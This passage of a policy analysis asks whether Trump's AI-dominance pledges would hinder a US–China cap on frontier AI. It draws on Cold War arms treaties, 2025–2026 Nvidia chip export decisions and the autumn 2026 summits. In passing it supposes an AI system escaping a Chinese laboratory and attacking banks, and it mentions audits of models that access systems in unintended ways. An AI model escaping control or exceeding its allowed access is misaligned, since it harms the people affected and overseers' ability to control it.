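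Nixon still had to win over the hawks. Kreps and colleagues write that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, demanded new weapons at the last minute. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Another aide, Alexander Haig, expected trouble from the Republican right but observed that its members had "nowhere else to go".

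Henry Jackson, a Democrat, was the most influential hawk in the Senate and the leading critic of the 1972 terms. He accepted the unequal missile numbers in return for White House support for an amendment calling for equality in the next agreement. A president who signed an equal cap on AI would probably face critics who, unlike Jackson, wanted more than equality.

The ABM Treaty is also evidence that a limit can be a way of competing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims of such agreements:

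- **Disarmament** reduces weapons in general, along with the power of the groups that promote them.
- **Stability** restricts the weapons that reward whoever strikes first.
- **Advantage** keeps a dangerous rival weaker, either through stricter limits on the rival or through equal limits on a technology that would help the rival more.

The Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. Its equal limit on defences gave the United States an advantage because the country led in missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Thin Soviet defences made those missiles more likely to get through.

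Nixon did not seek a ban on the multiple warheads themselves. *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) attributes this at least partly to opposition from Laird and the Joint Chiefs, whose support would have required too many concessions. Kissinger, however, blamed the Soviet side. So even a hawk won approval for his limits partly by exempting the technology his military most wanted. The exemption did not give the United States a permanent lead, because the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple warheads within a few years.

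A cap that limited only the training of new AI models could work similarly. Hawks might support it as a way to hold China back, and people worried about AI could support it for their own reasons. But Chinese leaders would also hear the hawks' argument. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own, and Japan later cheated on its commitments. The more openly a president presents a cap as a victory over China, the less reason China has to sign it or comply with it.

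### Carter and SALT II

President Jimmy Carter had the opposite reputation. In his inaugural address, he said the ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons. He then cancelled the B-1 bomber, a decision his secretary of state called "politically costly" because it made him look soft on defence. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, a broader treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, opponents could present it as one more concession.

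Carter struggled at first to find an endorser for the treaty. Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who had presidential ambitions, came out against it. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat well respected on military affairs, who was willing to support the treaty in return for a larger defence budget. Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent, when Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter resisted for months, partly because inflation was high and liberal senators objected to building up weapons that the treaty did not cover. On 12 December, he announced an increase of about 4 percent. Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter that the United States was still losing ground to the Soviet Union.

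The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of the month, and Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. Five years later, Miller blamed strong domestic opposition. Kreps and colleagues think Carter came much closer to ratification than people remember, and they cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have ratified the treaty in the second half of August. On their account, Soviet behaviour raised the premium until no concession Carter could reasonably make would have been enough.

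Carter and Nixon dealt with the Soviet Union at very different moments, so comparing them alone cannot isolate the effect of reputation. Kreps and colleagues therefore add a second pair, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Bush's Moscow Treaty limited deployed nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and Obama's New START limited them to 1,550.

| Agreement | President | Main price at home | Senate result |
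|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon | Weapons he mostly wanted anyway | 88–2 on each |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence increase of about 4% | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush | Very little | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over a decade for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

This comparison has its own flaws, since Russia had invaded Georgia in the meantime and New START contained a new inspection system that senators could criticize. But the pattern is the same in both pairs, and it doesn't mean that doves can't get treaties ratified. Across all the major US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties since 1945, Kreps and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties in the rate of ratification, although Democrats had to concede more to achieve it.

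### Reagan and the 1987 missile treaty

Ronald Reagan had an even stronger reputation as a hawk than Nixon. He went into politics as an anti-communist, and when he challenged President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976, he attacked détente, the easing of tension with Moscow. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, he called détente a "one-way street". Yet in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

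Conservative activists compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement, and the Republican senator Jesse Helms led the opposition in the Senate. The Senate still approved the treaty in 1988 by 93 to 5. Judging by the party percentages that Kreps and colleagues give, the five appear to have been four Republicans and one Democrat. Goldfien notes that public approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose as he negotiated more, whereas approval of Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation.

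These results are good evidence that a hawk can keep most of his own party behind an arms treaty. They are weaker evidence that voters forgive a broken promise, because Reagan broke no specific promise by signing. He had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up missiles of this kind, so in 1987 he could say that the Soviet Union had finally accepted his terms. Trump has made no comparable offer on AI. To defend an agreement as Reagan did, he would need to state acceptable terms well before signing it.

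Goldfien asks why Gorbachev, who was a dove and acted like one, was not an obstacle if hawks make the best peacemakers. His explanation is that Gorbachev faced no voters. A dove who does not have to win elections has little need of a hawk's credibility and can act on a wish to cooperate. Gorbachev removed hard-liners such as the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and made bold proposals without much concern for public opinion. Goldfien concludes that the most promising combination is a hawk leading a democracy and a dove leading an autocracy. He finds the same pairing in Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who made peace in the late 1970s.

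Reagan and Gorbachev each also had reasons to prefer dealing with the other. Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably by two to one when he came to sign the INF Treaty, and 60 percent thought him different from earlier Soviet leaders. Some of the support that scholars credit to Reagan's toughness may therefore have come from Gorbachev's popularity.

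Goldfien suggests that in the rivalry with China, a dovish leader in Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West. Trump's dominance language could at best establish him as the hawk. It might also make Beijing less willing to cooperate, since some researchers expect foreign governments and publics to doubt a hawk's sincerity. Reagan overcame such doubts with a counterpart who was eager for arms control. A more suspicious Chinese leader could read an American offer to cap frontier AI as an attempt to lock in the lead that Trump had promised to keep.

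### How far the comparison extends to AI

Much of the argument over acceptable arms control terms had been settled before these presidents signed. By the 1970s, even Senator Henry Jackson considered equality with the Soviet Union reasonable. Reagan could defend equal treatment on missiles by pointing out that the limit was zero for both sides. After a promise of AI dominance, accepting equal limits would itself be a concession, so a president's reputation for toughness would have more opposition to overcome.

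Limits on missiles were also easier to verify than limits on frontier AI would be. Satellites could photograph silos, and inspectors could watch a launcher being cut up. Inspectors could also count chips and data centres, but that would not reveal a better training method. The hawk's advantage at home depends on the president knowing more than the public about whether the rival will comply. If American intelligence cannot tell whether China is training a forbidden model, a hawk's signature is evidence only of the president's best guess.

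In AI, companies also know things that the government does not. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups lobby on arms control, and that on trade, where many do, the president has less of an information advantage and more people to win over with concessions. A cap on frontier AI would resemble trade in this respect. Senators could ask the leading developers, which have money at stake, whether the cap was safe or necessary. A president could recruit a friendly company to endorse the cap, but its rivals would suspect a commercial motive.

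A president might also find it harder to win support for an AI agreement through military spending. Carter and Obama could win support by funding weapons their treaties did not cover, and Moscow does not seem to have objected. But AI is useful in so many weapons and industries that China might see large American spending on, say, military applications of existing models as a way round the cap. Kreps and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, in which the foreign state cannot withdraw in response to the president's promises at home.

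A president seeking a cap on frontier AI could not count on the public indifference that surrounded New START, because AI affects people's jobs and daily lives far more directly than warhead limits did. Just before the Senate voted on New START, 83 percent of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they had heard little or nothing about it. If an AI cap attracted as little attention, a president would mostly have to satisfy a few senators and specialists, and the old slogans would matter less.

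### Whether a successor would inherit the advantage

A hawk's credibility comes partly from personal reputation and partly from party. Kreps and colleagues describe "party brands" that lead voters to expect toughness from Republicans and conciliation from Democrats. A Republican successor would start with some of this credibility but would have to earn the rest through a personal record. Mattes and Weeks provide some support for this, because they assigned reputation separately from party in their experiment and found that reputation had a large effect.

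A hawk who never promised dominance may therefore be the president best placed to sign a cap on frontier AI. Such a president would have a hawk's credibility without having to break a pledge, and could say that Trump had won the race and that the task now was to protect the result. A former member of the Trump administration would find this harder. Vance, for instance, made his own promises about American AI in Paris, which opponents could quote against him.

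A dovish successor would not be punished at home for going back on Trump's words, but would still have to concede more than a hawk would to get an agreement ratified. That president would need an endorser in Nunn's 1979 position, probably a Republican who had supported the AI race and could tell colleagues that the cap was safe.

If dominance language hardens opinion against any cap, it will also make ratification harder for every president after Trump. In the model, if senators become more hawkish while the president stays the same, the largest cut they will accept shrinks, and they begin to see presidents they once trusted as doves. A moderate successor might then have to make concessions to win endorsements for a cap that the Senate would have accepted from the same person in 2024.

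## Advanced chip sales to China after the dominance pledges

Twice in 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China products that the government had previously blocked. Many in his own party thought this was incompatible with AI dominance. If departing from the dominance pledge carried a heavy penalty, these approvals should have triggered it, because China was the country the United States was trying to beat.

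### Why advanced chips matter

Developers train frontier models on thousands of chips, so the number and speed of the chips determine how long training takes. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 chips, runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed, and wants to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so training would take 12 days. The weaker H20 can perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, so it would take 77 days. The H20 is much better at running finished models than at training new ones, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

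The United States has tried for years to limit China's access to advanced chips so that the Chinese military does not benefit from them, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### The decisions from April 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 sales blocked | Nvidia needs a licence for every sale to China |
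| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia pays the government 15% of the revenue |
| November 2025 | Controls on affiliates suspended | One-year pause in extending controls to affiliates of listed companies |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Approved customers only, with 25% for the government |
| January 2026 | New licensing rule | Case-by-case review and a limit on volume |
| November 2026 | Curbs on overseas data centres | Licences for chip exports to five countries and for large-scale remote access |

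Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a tightening that began in Biden's last weeks in office, and the April ban continued it. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials would grant licences after all. Nine days later, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which called for denying advanced chips to adversaries.

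The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also loosened restrictions on buyers that year by suspending its affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension.

The H200 decision went further than the H20 one, because the H200 is only one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced line. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences for China would be refused with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American orders, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

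Few sales followed. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Nvidia received H200 licences in May and that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips by December.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Commerce tightened export controls. It required licences to export the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere in the world would also need a licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing to Chinese companies, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Beijing condemned the rule and threatened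 countermeasures. But the administration left the H200 policy in place, and Commerce still considers those exports case by case.

### Dominance through dependence

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. The argument is that software written for Nvidia's chips is hard to adapt to other chips, and that if Washington cut Chinese developers off, they would have to switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Those suppliers would then earn more money, attract more programmers and eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries. Selling older chips would prevent this while American companies kept the best ones. The AI Action Plan had applied similar reasoning only to allies.

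By September 2026 the White House was instead presenting its export controls as strict. When Democrats accused Trump of weakness, his spokesman Kush Desai told Roll Call that the administration had implemented "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that Biden had let critical technologies flow overseas. Biden had allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China, though not the H200.

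Critics of the sales replied that China mainly lacked computing power, so each chip brought it closer to the American frontier. They also doubted that China would stay dependent on American chips, because Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington sells. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made this objection in the title of a November 2026 article, *You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*. In 2025, Beijing had already discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

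So few H200s reached China through licensed sales that they can hardly have made its developers dependent on American technology, as supporters of the sales argued, or given away much of the American lead, as opponents warned. But Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that they were trying to rent them in data centres abroad, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that computers containing them are being smuggled into China. Chinese companies therefore did depend on American technology to some extent, but little of that dependence came from the licensed H200 sales.

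### Republican objections in 2025

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, objected to the H20 reversal within days. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, also a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act in response, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October.

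Congress dropped the measure from the final bill in December. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, according to Faisal. Trump announced the H200 sales within days of that defeat. The January rule included a weaker version of Banks's idea. It required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply, but gave those customers no right to buy first.

At this stage the departure had done Trump very little political harm. Some Republicans complained, but he won the only legislative contest. The result fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that leaders are rarely punished for breaking a commitment, although Republican leaders may simply have wanted to avoid a fight with their own party's president.

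### The bills of 2026

In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had introduced the bill to let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. In March the committee approved a second bill, on tracking chips, by 42 votes to 0. By July, members were trying to put three measures into the next defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

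As Faisal describes the versions under negotiation in December, they would work at different points in the supply chain:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Banks led the effort in the Senate.
- **Chip Security Act.** Commerce would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent overseas. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Senate bill.
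- **MATCH Act.** Allies would have 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska sponsored it with another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader.

All three bills had Republican sponsors and substantial support before November. Reports then emerged that Huang had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. In Reuters's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said the news made legislation more likely. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw a consensus developing in Congress. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures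 for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the bills on 3 December. His approval was the last needed to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

Even if Congress passes these terms, they will not overturn Trump's December 2025 decision. The 18-month ban covers Blackwell-class chips, which are better than the H200, so Commerce could still license the H200 unless Congress objected to a particular sale.

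### Who took the blame

Republicans directed their anger mainly at Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said there was "an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls, according to *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (Hanson, 2026). At the hearing on 3 December, Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and Katie Britt of Alabama suggested he had been arrogant. The committee then authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a Republican, had proposed it, and no senator objected aloud, according to *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026).

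Trump was closely involved throughout. He announced the H200 sales himself and publicly supported Huang. Huang told the senators that Trump also phoned him twice during his brief absence as chief executive (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Yet Republicans mostly criticized Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and senior White House officials discussed whether to push him out. A president who signed a cap on frontier AI would find it harder to shift the blame.

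Democrats did blame Trump. In September, Schumer accused him of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". He was using the administration's own race metaphor against it, but he leads the opposing party and already wanted stricter controls.

The sales' effect on Trump's approval is unknown. Republicans suffered losses in the November 2026 midterms, but voters were judging his whole record, so the results alone cannot show the effect of one export policy.

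### Policy cost or audience cost

Most of the objections were about the danger of the sales, so they count as a policy cost. Kennedy, for example, said China wanted the chips to build AI and new weapons.

The clearest charge of inconsistency came from outside Congress. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. Their objection depends on the stated goal, so it resembles an audience cost, but it shows the reaction of only two policy experts. They also wrote after the scandal, when criticising chip policy was much easier.

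The timing also suggests that the penalty for inconsistency was not large. Trump had made the pledge and approved H200 sales by the end of 2025, so a large penalty should have appeared early in 2026. Committees did act that winter and spring, but the pressure grew sharply only after the allegations about Huang. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) likewise attributed the November rule to Commerce's wish to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and added that Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before meeting Xi.

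The pledge may have had a slower effect, leading Republicans to judge everything in AI policy by whether it helps the United States win the race. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that the country had to preserve its "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not accuse Trump of breaking a promise, but he did say, "Sitting this race out is not an option." It would be hard to persuade a senator who believes that to support a cap, whichever president signed it.

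### How far "dominance" stretches

Politicians and companies have used the same goal to justify opposite policies on chips:

| Speaker | What winning requires | Policy towards China |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, 2025 | Chinese developers who rely on American technology | Sell older chips |
| Industry groups, 2026 | Foreign customers who trust American products | Avoid new controls and tracking |
| Scott, 2026 | Keeping advanced technology out of China | Stop advanced chips reaching it |

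The industry groups, whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI, argued that the bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors. They told congressional leaders that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology was harmful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick over chip policy in the Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN. Trump blocked the H20, then allowed it, allowed the H200 and then tightened limits on access through other countries, without amending the dominance policy.

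A president could use this flexibility to defend a cap. If selling chips to China can count as a way to stay ahead, so can an agreement that stops China from catching up. Congress might even provide some of the tools for enforcing a cap, such as location tracking, on the grounds that they help win the AI race.

Everyone in the table agrees that American companies should keep building the most powerful AI they can, but they disagree about what to sell and to whom. A cap would require them to accept less development at home, and none of them has yet had to stretch "dominance" to justify that.

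### Differences between selling chips and signing a cap

Selling advanced chips to China helps it develop AI faster and leaves American developers free to continue, whereas a cap on frontier AI would slow both countries. People who care about the size of the American lead might dislike either policy, but those who mainly want the strongest possible American models lose nothing directly from an H200 sale. Their silence about chip sales in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that they would accept a cap.

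The sales also pleased Nvidia, one of the world's most powerful companies. Banks complained at the hearing that it had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill. A president who restricted training would not have that kind of lobbying support and might face similar lobbying against the restrictions.

Few voters follow the licensing of particular chips, so the case is much better evidence of how legislators and specialists react than of how the public does. A signed agreement to cap frontier AI would attract much more attention.

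Chip policy is also easy to adjust. When criticism grew, Commerce could tighten the rules on overseas data centres within weeks without changing the H200 decision. To change a signed cap on frontier AI, a president would have to renegotiate it with China or withdraw.

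## The slowdown debate and the talks with China in autumn 2026

Trump's chip sales to China did not limit what American developers could build. In September 2026 the heads of three of those developers asked for a slower pace of development, and less than two weeks later President Xi visited the White House with AI on the agenda. The months that followed are the closest so far to a test of whether the 2025 pledges stop an American president from accepting limits.

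### The September call for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed, as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which would endanger national security. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman scaled back OpenAI's development that month and wrote that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

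Amodei was asking for voluntary restraint rather than a cap. No other country would have had to slow down, and any company could have sped up again at any time.

Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising things "that won't happen". He also said "we can put guardrails" but did not describe any. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, took the remarks as a refusal.

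Trump's language hardened within a day. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he called such attempts part of a "sick conspiracy" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

These statements renewed the promise of July 2025. In his speech that month, Trump had treated AI's dangers as a reason to be first, and Superville and Tang describe a similar argument in Doonbeg, that winning would help to deal with the risks. When he called the fears a hoax, he went further than in 2025 and denied that the worst of those risks existed. A president who later justified a cap by citing the danger of losing control of AI would now have to explain that remark as well as the 2025 speech.

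But the reason he gave in Doonbeg was the American lead over China, which is mainly a reason not to slow down alone, since the United States could keep its lead if both countries slowed. His refusal is therefore good evidence that he would oppose restraint at home, but weaker evidence that he would oppose an agreement that also bound China. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, was already arguing for a joint slowdown, and said on television that weekend that the two countries should find it easy to cooperate on "mutual slowing".

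David Sacks, who by then co-chaired a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI executives that they set the pace of development and could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. A voluntary slowdown would suit Trump, who had promised dominance, because he would not have to sign an agreement or concede anything. But the executives, ABC News reported, felt heavy pressure to keep going because of their Chinese competitors, which is a problem only governments can solve.

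### Preparations for Xi's visit

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi came to Washington on 24 September. The talks were not a response to Amodei. By mid-September the mood was more urgent. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed the subject's prominence to fears of catastrophe. It advised readers not to rely on the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to rule out the possibility either.

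Chinese state media said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. If Chinese negotiators shared this view, they would probably have read an American offer of a cap as a sign of weakness and asked for more in return.

No such offer was likely, because eleven days before Xi arrived, Trump had publicly refused to slow American companies down. That left officials to work on information and procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent the pre-summit talks on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

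Meanwhile, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) argued in a brief published on 9 September that the summit should avoid strategic concessions and hold China to its earlier promises. It expected few major announcements and thought the meeting should serve as a "maintenance check" on what the two leaders had agreed in Beijing in May.

### What the Washington summit produced

The White House announced three results on AI late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet:

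- a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November;
- a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving the technology;
- an agreement to call it "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI.

The dialogue commits officials to talk, and the channel lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but neither restricts anyone. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

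If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American banks, that would presumably be an incident, and a call from Beijing could help prevent a military response. But Beijing would have no obvious reason to call if a Chinese company were planning to train a model ten times larger than any before it, because nothing would have gone wrong yet. A cap depends on notice of such plans, which American companies gave their own government under Biden's order until Trump revoked the order.

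The channel could still affect how politically difficult a later cap would be at home. A president could cite a serious incident as new information, and one that both governments had confirmed would be harder to dismiss than a warning from a company or a campaign group.

Both governments said on 26 September that they would set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows that a White House summary can call a decision joint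 when China treats it as American.

Xi's public remarks went no further towards a cap. He said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control and to make it serve people's well-being. That principle concerns the supervision of AI, so developers could train much stronger models and still claim to honour it.

The administration quickly limited what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A two-country cap would need inspectors and probably a joint body to run them. Opponents could easily apply Kratsios's language to both, even though a cap between two countries would not be global governance in the usual sense.

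### The voluntary accord and the task force

Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, two weeks after dismissing the call for a slowdown. He remained opposed afterwards, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States, as Kitson reported in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (2026).

Two days later, he announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting leaders of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies promised to use internal controls to ensure that their technology behaves as intended, and to act promptly when it does not. They also agreed to work with outside auditors, who would check the controls and whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

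Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". TechSpot found no penalty for companies that ignored it. Companies also appeared free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. The accord does not limit computation or capabilities, or require a waiting period between models. A company that took it seriously might delay a model until the company judged that its controls worked.

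Trump signed the accord, which accepted the need for controls on frontier AI, two weeks after calling the alarm about such systems a hoax. This did not contradict the dominance pledge, because the companies gave up nothing that would slow them down. At the same event he promoted data centres and said that communities should oppose them only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor".

He also signed an order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new "era" describes the change. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new term could make a cap harder to explain. Supporters of limits, including Scher and colleagues, use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, and they want to prevent its creation while keeping ordinary AI. In official documents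 the same word now covers even a customer-service chatbot, so a president announcing a ban on superintelligence would first have to explain which systems it covered.

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit. This is closer to refusing a cap than anything he said in Ireland, because here the proposal was to act with China. It also seems inconsistent with a dialogue on AI risks that he and Xi had agreed to the week before.

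Trump had said at the signing that a board would oversee the safety of AI, without naming its members. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The choice of an intelligence official suggests that Trump is at least as interested in foreign threats and misuse as in the companies' own development of AI. Creating the task force does not itself impose limits, though it may recommend them.

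In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. His position had hardly changed since mid-September, though his tone was softer than in his "hoax" remark. He had already said in Doonbeg that "we can put guardrails", with the same condition about China.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug.

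Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI vary. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It added that the two men had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed its definition. This report is weak evidence of a commitment, since it came from a financial news site and gave no terms. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), which amounts to a plan for further talks.

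Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans must take part in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" may start without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle already under way would break the first rule but might comply with the second.

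*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces an account of the meeting by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In that account, Xi calls for more communication and coordination against the security risks of AI, and for AI to stay under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention minimum guardrails or a military agreement.

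| Subject | Trump administration | Chinese government or state media |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| The name "super intelligence", September | Both countries will use it | China "respects" it |
| AI safety, November | The leaders will work out joint measures | The countries should communicate and coordinate more |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account |

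Bessent may be right despite the gap on military decisions, because governments leave things out of such accounts and Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons. But Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, and it is hard to hold China to a commitment that only the United States has described in detail. The Chinese account also uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's words and "super intelligence" only for Trump's, which looks more like respect for the new name than adoption of it.

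On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he was opposing global rules that might constrain the technology. His reason was the risk to innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

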